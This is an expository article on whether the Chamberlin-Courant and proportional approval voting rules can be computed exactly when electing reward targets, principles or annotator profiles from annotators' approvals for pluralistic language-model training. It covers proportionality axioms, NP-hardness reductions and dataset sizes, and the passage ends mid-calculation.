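# Exact Chamberlin-Courant and PAV aggregation of annotator approvals: is it tractable for training on pluralistic feedback?

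## What do Chamberlin-Courant and PAV compute from approvals?

Chamberlin-Courant (CC) and proportional approval voting (PAV) are rules for electing a committee of fixed size. Each voter approves the candidates they find acceptable, and the rule picks the committee with the highest score based on those approvals. The rules can be used to elect parliaments and boards, but the candidates need not be people. Lackner and Skowron (2020), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, also list film recommendations, search results and sites for public facilities. A newer proposal is to use the rules in training AI models, where the voters are the people who rate a model's behaviour and the winners are the objectives developers train it towards.

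Developers usually train a language model on human feedback in two steps. First, annotators rate or compare responses, and the developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a response and estimates, as a single number, how much the annotators would like it. Then the developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers. This works less well when annotators disagree for good reasons, because a reward model fitted to everyone's ratings at once approximates their average. Suppose nine people judge how a chatbot should answer a medical worry. Six want a short answer, two want a long one that goes through the evidence, and one wants only a referral to a doctor. The short answer has the best average, so training pushes the model towards it every time, and the other three people's ratings don't affect the outcome. More ratings in the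 same proportions would not change this, because the average would stay the same.

Electing a committee is a way to keep several objectives where averaging leaves one.

### From ballots to a score

There are n annotators, m candidates and k seats. A candidate is anything that could serve as a reward target, or objective for later training: a response, a reward model, a written principle, or an annotator's preference profile. The approval ballot Aᵢ is the set of candidates that annotator i finds acceptable. A committee W is a set of k candidates. For each annotator, both rules use only |Aᵢ ∩ W|, the number of committee members on the ballot.

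CC counts the annotators for whom that number is at least one:

CC(W) = number of annotators i with |Aᵢ ∩ W| ≥ 1

PAV also gives credit for further approved members, but less for each:

PAV(W) = Σᵢ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/|Aᵢ ∩ W|)

An annotator who approves no committee member adds nothing to either score. Each rule elects a committee with the highest score, and some convention has to break ties.

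CC and PAV are both Thiele rules. A Thiele rule has weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ … ≥ 0, and an annotator who approves t members of a committee contributes w₁ + … + wₜ to its score. The weights (1, 0, 0, …) give CC and (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) give PAV. Equal weights (1, 1, 1, …) give plain approval voting, which selects the k candidates with the most approvals.

Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer and mathematician, proposed all three in 1895. According to Janson's *Phragmén's and Thiele's Election Methods* (2016), Thiele thought that the right weights depend on what the committee is for. He chose equal weights for a governing body, where each new member matters as much as the first, and (1, 0, 0, …) for a committee that investigates some question, which has no use for several people of the same opinion. For the cases in between, above all the election of representatives, he chose the harmonic weights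 of PAV. John Chamberlin and Paul Courant arrived at their rule independently in 1983, for voters who rank the candidates. Each voter gives every candidate a score, and only the best-scored committee member counts. Scoring approved candidates 1 and the rest 0 gives the approval version. Forest Simmons, who reinvented PAV in 2001, gave it its present name.

Thiele described the weighted sum as the voter's "satisfaction". Janson reports an old objection that Thiele seems to have judged the rules by their results and then picked a satisfaction function to match. The objection is probably fair, and it also applies to reward targets. The 1/2 in PAV does not measure how much an annotator gains from a second acceptable target, so any justification for it lies in its effect on groups.

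Approval ballots also don't let a voter say that two candidates would work well together, or that they should never both win. A blank can mean that the voter is either neutral towards the candidate or opposed to it, as Lackner and Skowron point out. This matters for a chatbot because neither CC nor PAV deducts anything for a target that some annotators find offensive.

### Nine annotators and two seats

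The same nine annotators now consider four candidates. Candidate a is a short answer, b is a short answer with one practical step added, c is the long answer with the evidence, and d is the bare referral. Six annotators approve {a, b}, two approve {c} and one approves {d}. A committee has two seats, so six committees are possible.

| Committee | Annotators covered (CC score) | PAV score | Total approvals |
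|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| {a, c} or {b, c} | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| {a, d} or {b, d} | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| {c, d} | 3 | 3 | 3 |

CC elects {a, c}, which covers 8 annotators, while {a, b} covers 6. {b, c} also covers 8, and we break the tie alphabetically. PAV elects {a, b}, which scores 9 against 8 for {a, c}. Once a has a seat, b adds half a point for each of six annotators, or 3 points in total, while c adds a full point for each of two. If four annotators approved c instead of two, PAV would also elect {a, c}. Any Thiele rule with w₁ = 1 and w₂ above 1/3 elects {a, b} here, so the result does not depend on PAV's harmonic weights.

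If developers trained on the two CC winners, they would have one target for short answers and one for long, evidenced ones. Whether they built two versions of the model or one that switches, eight of the nine annotators would have a target they accept, and only the person who wanted a referral would have none. Under PAV, both targets would be short answers. The majority would have a choice of styles, but the three annotators who wanted long answers would have no target they accept, as with the averaged reward.

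PAV allocates seats roughly in proportion to group size, so it doesn't protect minorities as such. With two seats for nine annotators, a pair's proportional share is less than half a seat. With a third seat, PAV elects {a, b, c}, which represents the pair. CC would give the third seat to d, so that every annotator is represented.

A weakness of CC is that the committee {a, c} does not show that six people support a and only two support c. If developers gave both targets equal weight in training, two annotators would steer half of it. To avoid this, developers would have to account for group sizes separately. PAV is vulnerable to near-duplicates. If b were only a paraphrase of a, {a, b} would still score 9 and the second seat would be wasted, whereas under CC a second candidate with the same supporters adds nothing to the score.

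PAV can choose a different committee from a plain count of approvals, although both choose {a, b} in the nine-annotator case. Lackner and Skowron give an example with 100 voters and three seats in which 66 approve {a, b, c}, 33 approve {d} and one approves {e}. Plain approval voting seats a, b and c. PAV seats a, b and d, with a score of 132 against 121, so two thirds of the voters get two thirds of the committee. CC seats d, e and one of the majority's three candidates, so a single voter fills a third of the committee. This is useful if that voter is an annotator who holds a rare but serious view, but if the annotator clicked at random, CC has selected a reward target based on noise.

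### When a group has a claim to a seat

Examples give limited help in choosing between rules, so researchers state general guarantees and check which rules always meet them. The standard guarantees come from *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014). If n annotators share k seats, each seat represents n/k of them. A committee provides justified representation (JR) if every group of at least n/k annotators who all approve a common candidate includes at least one annotator who approves a committee member.

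JR never requires more than one seat per group. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires more for larger groups that agree on more candidates. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, EJR requires that in any group of at least ℓ · n/k annotators who agree on at least ℓ candidates, at least one person approves ℓ or more committee members. The stronger requirement that every person in the group be represented is sometimes impossible to meet, even for ℓ = 1.

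With nine annotators and two seats, n/k is 4.5. Only the six who approve {a, b} are a large enough group to claim a seat, and all nine would have to agree on two candidates to claim both. So {a, b} and {a, c} both provide EJR. The guarantees therefore don't determine whether to use CC or PAV here, and they don't entitle the pair who want long answers to a seat.

The rules differ in a more lopsided case. Suppose there are three seats and 100 annotators, of whom 98 approve {a, b}, one approves {c} and one approves {d}. CC elects c, d and either a or b, which covers all 100 annotators. This violates EJR because the 98 agree on two candidates and exceed the 67 needed for a claim to two seats, but each gets only one approved candidate. PAV elects a, b and either c or d.

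CC and PAV can disagree even when no annotator is a lone dissenter. Aziz and colleagues also construct a profile with eight annotators and four seats. Annotators 1 to 4 approve one candidate each, c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ respectively. Annotators 5 to 8 approve the same four, one each, and all four annotators also approve a and b. CC elects {c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄} because it is the only committee that covers everyone. But annotators 5 to 8 make up half of the electorate and agree on two candidates, so EJR requires that at least one of them approve at least two committee members. PAV elects a, b and two of the others, which leaves two annotators with nobody they approve. No committee on this profile both covers everyone and satisfies EJR, so a developer who wants every annotator covered and every large group represented in proportion will sometimes have to give up one or the other.

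CC always provides JR but can fail EJR, while PAV always provides EJR. To see why PAV does, suppose it has elected W, and some group of at least ℓ · n/k annotators breaks EJR. Then the whole group approves some candidate c outside W, and each of them approves at most ℓ − 1 members of W. Adding c would raise the score by at least 1/ℓ per person, so by at least n/k in all. Under the harmonic weights, an annotator with j approved members loses 1/j if any one of them is removed, and these j possible losses add up to exactly 1. Over all annotators they add up to at most n, so removing some one of the k members lowers the score by at most n/k. Replacing that member with c therefore does not lower the score, and in the case of an exact tie, a slightly longer argument finds a swap that raises it. This contradicts W having the highest score, so no such group exists.

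Only the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on make the sum exactly 1. Aziz and colleagues prove that no other Thiele rule with w₁ = 1 provides EJR. If some weight wⱼ is above 1/j, large groups can crowd out a group entitled to one seat, and even JR fails. If some weight is below 1/j, large groups can get too little representation, which is how CC fails EJR.

Brill and Peters (2023), in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, noticed that this proof never uses the group's agreement on ℓ candidates, only one unelected candidate whom they all approve. Dropping the unused condition gives a stronger guarantee, EJR+, which requires that there be no unelected candidate c and number ℓ such that at least ℓ · n/k annotators approve c and each of them approves fewer than ℓ committee members. PAV provides EJR+ by the same proof. The difference between EJR and EJR+ appears with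 just two seats and two annotators, one approving {x, y} and the other {x, z}. The committee {y, z} provides EJR, because the annotators share only one candidate and so have no joint claim to two seats. It violates EJR+, because both approve x and each approves only one committee member. PAV always seats x in this case. CC may leave out x, the only candidate both approve, because any two of the three candidates cover both annotators and so all three committees tie.

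EJR+ looks like the more useful standard for annotator data because large groups that agree on several candidates seem to be rare. Brill and Peters cite simulations in which even a randomly drawn committee had a fair chance of providing EJR, so passing that test is weak evidence for a rule. EJR+ is also easy to audit. For every unelected candidate and every ℓ, an auditor counts the candidate's approvers who approve fewer than ℓ committee members and compares the count with ℓ · n/k. No comparably fast check is known for EJR. The field has not settled on either version. Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, find that papers pick one or the other, often without giving a reason. Their case for EJR+ rests partly on monotonicity, the principle that a proportional committee should remain proportional when its members gain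 approvals. Rules faster than PAV also provide EJR+, which matters for tractability.

Even EJR+ permits outcomes that few people would call proportional. In another profile from Aziz and colleagues, 20 voters fill ten seats. Fourteen of them approve the same nine candidates. The other six all approve x₁; three of them also approve y, and the other three also approve z. PAV elects x₁ and all nine of the large group's candidates, so the six are 30 per cent of the voters but approve only one of the ten winners. Replacing one of the nine with y would subtract 14 × 1/9, about 1.56, from the PAV score and add only 3 × 1/2, or 1.5. A minority of annotators who agree on one thing and differ on the rest could be underrepresented in the same way.

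### The vocabulary of computational cost

Using these rules requires finding the committee with the highest score. This takes six additions for nine annotators and two seats. Janson reports Thiele's example of 30 candidates for ten seats, which gives 30,045,015 possible committees. Thiele judged the full search impractical and proposed two shortcuts. A computer can easily search 30 million committees, but the number grows rapidly as candidates and seats are added.

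Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. Finding a winning committee is NP-hard for CC and PAV, and *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations* (Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for essentially every Thiele rule except plain approval voting. NP-hardness concerns how running time grows on the worst inputs, so a particular election may still be easy to solve.

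Parameterized complexity measures how running time depends on some quantity p that may be small in practice, such as the number of seats or the length of the longest ballot. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in p if an algorithm solves it in f(p) times a polynomial in the input size, where f may be any computable function, however fast it grows. A problem is in XP if it can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed p, but with an exponent that may grow with p.

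The difference has an enormous effect on running time. Suppose p is 10 and the input size n is 1,000. An algorithm that takes 2^p × n steps needs about a million steps, which take a thousandth of a second on a machine that does a billion steps per second. An algorithm that takes n^p steps needs 10^30, which would take the same machine about 30 trillion years. Doubling the input size doubles the first running time and multiplies the second by 1,024.

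When p is the number of seats, k, trying every committee is an XP method, because there are at most m^k committees and each can be scored quickly. An FPT algorithm for a problem that is W[1]-hard for p would give FPT algorithms for a whole class of problems for which none has been found, such as finding p points in a network that are all linked to each other. W[2]-hardness ties a problem to a class that is at least as large, so it is also a reason not to expect an algorithm that removes p from the exponent of m. *Parameterized Complexity of Multiwinner Determination* (Yang and Wang, 2021) lists CC as W[2]-hard and PAV as W[1]-hard for the number of seats, so a small committee alone does not bring either rule into FPT.

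An FPT algorithm can still be impractical, because f(p) may be very large. If f(p) = 2^p, the factor is about a thousand at p = 10 but more than 10^18 at p = 60, which is too large for the algorithm to finish in practice.

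## What are the voters, candidates and seats when training a model?

The proposal to treat annotators' feedback as votes came out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) pointed out that developers already combine conflicting judgements whenever they fit one reward model to everybody's ratings, but without choosing a rule for doing so. They argued that developers should choose one deliberately. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, have compared such rules since the 1950s.

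The simplest design in the paper adds one step to ordinary training, a voting rule that merges several annotators' rankings of the same responses to a prompt. Developers then fit the reward model to the result. A more ambitious design first trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. Developers can then use it to simulate a large, representative electorate, either during training or each time a user sends a prompt. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest multi-winner rules, the family that includes CC and PAV. With such a rule, a simulated electorate could pick three responses, which the system would combine into one answer listing three typical views. The paper leaves open which rule to use and what the candidates should be.

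Much of the research since then still selects a single winner. Halpern, Micha and colleagues survey it in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) and specify what the "average" in an averaged reward is. With unlimited comparisons, and a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score, the standard fitting method ranks responses by Borda count, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. This favours answers that most people find tolerable over answers that some people love and others hate. The method in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also produces one reward model, but its rankings conflict with unanimous or majority preferences less often than the standard method's do.

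Voting theorists have meanwhile become interested in AI. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026) lists AI alignment among the uses of committee elections and treats the CC score as the only established formal measure of diverse representation. But few people have applied the theorists' voting rules to alignment researchers' data.

### Annotators in existing datasets

An election needs several people to judge the same candidates, and most feedback datasets don't provide that. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced Community Alignment partly to fill this gap. In it, 3,603 people from five countries repeatedly chose the best of four responses. PRISM, an earlier collection, has 1,500 annotators and focuses on conversations about values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead used language models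 to turn answers to an international values survey into about 500,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response. The answers came from 2,000 respondents, 100 in each of 20 countries.

| Dataset | Annotators | Responses per choice | Annotators per prompt | Choices per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 4 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | median 67 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | usually up to 4 | 1 | median 19 |
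| PLURAL | 2,000 survey respondents | 2 | 1 | mean about 250 |

The typical annotator took part in 26 conversations in Community Alignment and six in PRISM. PLURAL's respondents all come from the same survey, but the language models wrote new prompts for each one, so no two vote on the same responses. In some smaller datasets, several annotators do judge the same comparison. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, report an average of 3.5 annotators per comparison in HelpSteer2, 4.0 in MultiPref and 7.56 in Reddit TL;DR.

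Whether annotators should count as voters depends on why the developers asked them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have some authority of their own as representatives of a population. If they are only standing in for the developers, disagreement is mostly noise, and giving a dissenting minority its own reward target would preserve mistakes. Committee rules make most sense when annotators have their own authority, or when the developers want evidence about how opinion in a community divides.

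Coyne argues that authority requires a random or representative sample, as well as developers who agree to be bound by it. Requiring such a sample reduces the number of voters, n. Zhang and colleagues could balance only 2,215 of their 3,603 annotators on age, gender and ethnicity. The equivalent part of PRISM, which covers the US and the UK, has 473 people.

### Electing responses to one prompt

The most direct set-up treats the responses to a single prompt as the candidates and the people who judged them as the voters. In Community Alignment, each prompt has four candidates (m = 4), and the 2,582 shared prompts each have at least 10 voters (n ≥ 10). With two seats, there are six possible committees.

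More voters barely increase the computation. Before collecting the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, with four responses per prompt, so each prompt had about 5,000 voters. But four candidates allow only 15 different non-empty ballots, so a computer can count identical ballots together and compare the six committees almost instantly.

The number of candidates can grow because a language model can produce as many responses as developers ask for. In their tests of reward models, Halpern and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. No annotator will read 100 answers to the same question, so votes on that many candidates have to come from models of people. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used 1,000 simulated users and up to 19 responses for each of 4,898 prompts. There are 969 possible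 committees of three when there are 19 responses, and 161,700 when there are 100.

A voting rule can only elect responses that have been sampled, and a language model's samples tend to be similar. Zhang and colleagues checked sets of four independently sampled responses to everyday prompts. On average, only 15 per cent of the sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values, although many of the people surveyed preferred such responses. The figure rose to 60 per cent when the researchers used a single prompt to request four responses that represent diverse values. Changing the prompt probably does more for minorities here than changing the voting rule. Similar samples also lead to near-duplicates, which can waste a seat under PAV.

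Developers would have to hold this election once per prompt. At one second per election, the shared prompts in Community Alignment would take 43 minutes, much less time than a training run takes. If the system instead held a simulated election every time a user asked something, every answer would take a second longer.

### Electing reward models or policies

Developers can instead train a pool of reward models or policies and elect a few of them. A policy is a language model viewed as a rule for answering prompts. The election happens once per training run, so a day of computing would be acceptable.

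The ballots have to come from annotators' behaviour because annotators can't vote on these candidates directly. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of asking people to rank neural networks by inspecting their weights, from which developers would learn nothing about what those people value. A natural method is to count a reward model as approved by an annotator if it agrees often enough with the annotator's recorded choices.

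Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, built a pool of this kind using data from Arena, a website where users compare responses from two language models and vote for the better one. They fitted 389 rankings of 52 language models, one to all the votes and the others to votes in a particular language, language family, type of task or combination of these. Each ranking gives every language model a score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that one language model beats the other. The rankings are in effect very simple reward models, in which a response's score depends only on which language model wrote it. Arena doesn't publish voters' identities, so Moondra and colleagues treated each of 89,193 decisive votes as a separate voter.

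Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) also start from Arena's data in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, but their candidates are the language models themselves. The researchers look for k winning models such that, for any excluded model, the share of users who prefer it to all k winners does not exceed a limit proportional to 1/k. This resembles JR for voters who rank candidates rather than approve them.

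The number of seats, k, is small here because each extra target costs money to train and adds less than the one before. Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models on four datasets and measured how well the share of models preferring a response matched the share of annotators who preferred it. Two to four models often did noticeably better than any single reward model could, and the gains tapered off at around six. Moondra and colleagues aimed for portfolios of three to ten.

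### Electing written principles

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to criticise and revise its own responses. The revised responses and the model's judgements about which responses follow the principles become training data. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project that Conitzer and colleagues cite, took public input on which principles to include. If members of the public approve or reject proposed principles, they are the voters, the principles are the candidates, and an election can produce the list.

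Existing lists suggest that m would be in the hundreds. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) uses a pool of 100 rules and mentions another of 133, though a trained selector, not a vote, picks the most relevant rules for each example. Opinion selection in online deliberation has the same structure as a vote on principles. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), the candidates are written opinions that users approve or reject, and JR is one of the criteria for choosing among them.

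Values surveys suggest how many people might take part. The survey behind PLURAL reached 156,658 people in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues sorted its questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern what people ought to do, rather than what they do or what they believe about the world. A developer could treat agreement with such items as approval of a principle, with n = 2,000 for the published sample. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare case in which everyone judged every item. Thirty-nine people in Thailand rated all 1,020 items about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, which took 39,780 ratings. A consultation with thousands of participants would leave most participant-item pairs unrated.

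The seats also work differently in Constitutional AI, which repeatedly draws one principle from the list and has the model revise its response to follow it. If ten principles have equal chances of being drawn, a person who approves one of them agrees with the instruction in a tenth of the revisions, and a person who approves five agrees in half. CC scores these two people the same, so PAV seems the better fit. CC would suit the list better if each elected principle were used to define a separate reward target.

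Conitzer and colleagues also mention a reversed arrangement, in which the principles are the voters and rank the system's responses. Then n is the number of principles, and people either voted earlier or do not vote at all.

### Electing annotators' own profiles

In the last set-up, the candidates are the annotators themselves. Each annotator's preference profile is both a ballot and a candidate, so m equals n. Both numbers are 1,500 for PRISM, 2,000 for PLURAL and 3,603 for Community Alignment.

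Profiles need a form that a computer can compare. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a method that learns a small number of basic reward functions from everyone's choices and describes each person by how much weight they put on each function. A person's reward model is the weighted sum of these functions. Earlier work that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights. The method also gets around PRISM's lack of shared prompts, because two people can have similar weights even if they never judged the same response.

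An annotator then approves every profile within some distance of their own. *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025) studies elections of this form, where voters and candidates are points in space and voters approve the candidates near enough to them. For Community Alignment, a computer could easily check the roughly 13 million pairs of voter and candidate. The difficulty is the number of possible committees, which is about 7 × 10²³ for eight seats and 3,603 profiles.

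Electing real people's profiles lets a developer say whose views a target represents, but restricting the choice to those profiles can prevent proportional representation. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constructs four rankings of six candidates such that no pair of them satisfies any of the paper's three tests of proportional representation. Two of those tests can always be met if developers can generate new rankings instead of picking from the existing ones.

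One election per training run would again be enough. Freedman proposes gathering new preferences periodically as society's values change, and each round would require a new election.

### How a threshold turns ratings into approvals

Most annotators give ratings or pick a favourite instead of filling in approval ballots, so developers have to convert these responses into approvals. For ratings, they usually set a threshold τ, and annotator i's ballot Aᵢ contains every candidate that i rated τ or higher. Raising τ can remove candidates from a ballot but never add any.

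Suppose ten annotators rate four responses from 1 to 10, and two responses can win.

| Annotators | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 2 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Three | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Two | 9 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

At τ = 7 every ballot has one name on it, and CC and PAV both elect {x, z}, which covers eight people. At τ = 6 every ballot also includes y. Since y alone covers everybody, all committees containing y tie for first under CC, while PAV elects {x, y}. At τ = 2 everyone approves everything and all committees tie. With the same ratings, the second seat can go to a minority's favourite or to a compromise that nobody rated above 6, depending on the threshold. The choice of τ therefore affects the result about as much as the choice of voting rule.

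Developers who use a fixed threshold also assume that people use the scale in the same way. A strict annotator may give nothing above 6 and end up with an empty ballot. Developers can instead use a relative threshold, such as counting every response within two points of a person's top rating as approved. Then no ballot is empty, but an annotator who disliked all the responses still appears to approve at least one.

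Any threshold discards information. Kagrecha and colleagues describe how a policy on abortion and one on traffic could each have 60 per cent approval on a yes-or-no question, even though opinion on abortion is far more polarised. They report that training datasets have used scales of 3 to 19 points, so the ratings often contain detail that a threshold would remove.

Choices give shorter ballots than ratings do. When an annotator picks one response out of two or four, the dataset records only one approval. If every ballot has one approval, nobody can approve two winners, so CC and PAV both elect the k candidates that the most people chose, which can be found by counting. The votes in Community Alignment have this form, so finding the exact winners is easy on that dataset unless developers add approvals that the annotators never gave. A single choice probably understates what people would accept,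 though, since picking the best of four answers doesn't mean rejecting the other three.

Comparing annotators with reward models produces longer ballots. Suppose an annotator approves a reward model if it agrees with at least 70 per cent of their choices. For the median annotator, that means 14 of 19 choices in PRISM and 47 of 67 in Community Alignment. If every choice were between two responses, a reward model that guessed at random would reach 14 of 19 about 3 per cent of the time, so a pool of 100 such models would still put about three on the ballot. The chance of reaching 47 of 67 by guessing is below one in a thousand.

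Moondra and colleagues count a vote as covered by a ranking if the ranking gave the vote's winner at least a threshold probability of winning. With a threshold of 70 per cent, the single ranking fitted to all the data covers only about 11 per cent of the votes. With a threshold of 50 per cent, a ranking only has to favour the model that won, and four rankings together cover at least 95 per cent. A developer can always report high coverage by lowering the threshold.

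With annotators' profiles, each annotator approves everyone whose profile is within a threshold distance of their own. If the threshold is very small, people approve only themselves, so any eight winners cover exactly eight people and every committee of eight ties. If the threshold is wide enough to include 5 per cent of the other annotators in Community Alignment, the average ballot has about 181 names.

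### What happens to the winners

Once the rule has elected k targets, developers can train a separate policy towards each. The resources needed grow roughly with k, although small add-on sets of parameters called LoRA adapters let several policies share most of one model. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use the resulting policies. The system can query every policy and either show the answers side by side or condense them into one statement. It can select the policy that best matches the user's stated preferences. Or it can pick a policy at random for each request, with each policy's probability set by its weight.

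The choice between these options affects how many annotators are satisfied. In the earlier example with nine annotators, CC's two targets are a short answer for six of them and a long one for two. If users can choose their policy, all eight get answers they accept every time. If the system picks at random with equal weights, an average request satisfies four of the nine. Weights of 6 to 2, in line with the groups' sizes, raise this to five. Both mixtures satisfy fewer people than the averaged reward they were meant to replace, which would always give the short answer and satisfy six. But with the 6 to 2 weights, the two who want long answers get one a quarter of the time instead of never.

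CC therefore makes most sense when the system can tell which target suits whom, because its score assumes that one acceptable target is enough. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* simulated a router that picked from 19 responses per prompt. When the router used each user's preferences, its pick beat a fixed response from Gemini 2.5 Pro 68 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when it used only the average user's preferences. A router that uses the prompt but ignores the user brings back much of the averaging that the election was supposed to avoid.

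Developers can also apply the weights one step earlier, by combining the elected reward models into a single reward and training one policy on it. This is cheaper to train and deploy, but it averages the targets again, though with weights the developers have chosen openly. Freedman avoids averaging by having a jury of personalised reward models vote on candidate responses each time.

Having several policies has drawbacks besides the extra computing. Conitzer and colleagues compare it to a group that splits up for dinner because it can't agree on a restaurant. That works for dinner, but having several policies may divide people unnecessarily, and a national government may want one system for all its citizens. Systems trained towards different goals could also conflict with each other.

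### Has anyone trained a model on an elected committee?

Apparently, no training run has chosen its reward targets with an exact CC or PAV committee. Searches of research preprints up to December 2026 found none, but a company could have done so without publishing it.

Moondra and colleagues came closest to the computation. They used an integer program, which finds a provably best solution, to find the smallest set of rankings that covers 95 per cent of the votes. This reverses CC by fixing the coverage and minimising the number of seats. At the 50 per cent threshold, the exact method needed four rankings. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the ranking that covers the most uncovered votes, needed five. They ran all the computing on a laptop. Their purpose was to evaluate language models, and they didn't train one on the result.

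The nearest work on training is *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which trained Llama models on PRISM using panels of annotators chosen by sortition, a lottery designed to produce a representative group. Models trained on a "hard" panel ranked above models trained on all of PRISM at both sizes compared. The lottery makes the electorate more representative, but training still produces one model with one target.

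Freedman, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, built a working pipeline with simulated annotators. It draws jurors at random, in equal numbers from each period. The jurors elect a single response by instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes. Freedman chose this rule because near-duplicate responses don't affect its outcome, and suggests justified representation as a possible standard for selecting the jury. PAV meets that standard, so electing the jury would be a natural first use for it.

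### Sizes of the four set-ups

The ranges below are based on the datasets and the pools that researchers have built. The seat numbers for reward models and profiles are based on the ensembles described above. The figure of ten seats for principles is an assumption.

| Candidates | Voters (n) | Candidates (m) | Seats (k) | Elections | Possible committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses, human votes | 10 or more; about 5,000 in a survey | 4 | 2 | one per prompt | 6 |
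| Responses, simulated votes | 1,000 | 19 to 100 | 3 | one per prompt or user request | 969 to 161,700 |
| Reward models or policies | 1,500 to 3,603 people, or 89,193 single votes | 10 to 389 | 4 | one per training run | 210 to 939 million |
| Written principles | 39 to 2,000 | 100 to 133 | 10 | one per training run | 17 trillion to 340 trillion |
| Annotators' profiles | 1,500 to 3,603 | equal to n | 8 | one per training run | 6 × 10²⁰ to 7 × 10²³ |

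## Why is the exact best committee hard to find in general?

Under CC and PAV, a candidate's contribution to a committee's score depends on how much its supporters overlap with those of the other winners, so a computer can't find the best committee by sorting candidates by a fixed score. Sorting by number of approvals does work for plain approval voting, because each candidate adds a fixed amount to the total, whoever else wins. A huge number of possible committees therefore does not make an election hard by itself. With eight seats and the 3,603 profiles in Community Alignment, approval voting chooses from the same 7 × 10²³ committees as CC and PAV.

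CC is the same problem as maximum coverage, a standard computer science problem in which the task is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Each candidate corresponds to the set of annotators who approve it, and a committee's CC score is the number of annotators who appear in at least one of its members' sets. Any maximum coverage problem can also be turned into an election, with sets as candidates and elements as annotators. Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) point out in *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* that known hardness results for maximum coverage, including limits on approximation, therefore apply to CC.

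### Turning a graph into an election

Theorists usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by reduction. They show how to rewrite any instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one, so that a fast algorithm for the new problem would also solve the old one. For elections, they usually apply this to the yes-or-no question of whether some committee of k candidates scores at least s. Anyone who could find the best committee quickly could also answer this question quickly, so if the question is hard, finding the best committee is too.

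Yang and Wang reduce partial vertex cover, an NP-hard problem about graphs, to CC. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of them joined in pairs by edges, and the problem asks whether some κ vertices together touch at least ℓ edges. The reduction turns each vertex into a candidate and each edge into an annotator who approves exactly the two candidates at its ends, and it sets the number of seats to κ. An annotator then approves a committee member exactly when their edge touches a chosen vertex, so the committee's CC score equals the number of edges touched. A fast algorithm for CC would therefore also solve partial vertex cover quickly.

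In a small example, the candidates a, b, c, d and e are the vertices of a ring, and five annotators each approve two neighbors: {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d}, {d, e} and {e, a}. Each candidate has two supporters, so two seats can satisfy at most four annotators. {a, c} satisfies four, but {a, b} satisfies only three, because one annotator approves both winners. Three seats can satisfy all five annotators, for example with {a, c, d}, but {a, b, c} leaves out the annotator who approves {d, e}.

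This example has only ten committees to compare for either number of seats, and the ring's symmetry makes the answer obvious. In a large, irregular graph, choosing one vertex makes its neighbours less valuable, which can make the vertices next to those neighbours better choices, and so on across the graph. Nobody knows a general way to settle all these choices without something close to a full search.

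### The same construction for PAV

PAV gives some credit for a second approved winner, so the count changes a little. It is simplest on a regular graph, where every vertex has the same number of edges, r. Each candidate then has r supporters, and any k winners receive rk approvals in total. An annotator who approves one winner accounts for one approval and adds 1 to the PAV score. An annotator who approves two winners accounts for two approvals but adds only 1 + 1/2. Each such annotator therefore lowers the score by one half from its maximum of rk. Under CC the loss is a whole point. If e is the number of annotators with both approved candidates elected, then:

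PAV(W) = rk − e/2

CC(W) = rk − e

In the ring, r is 2:

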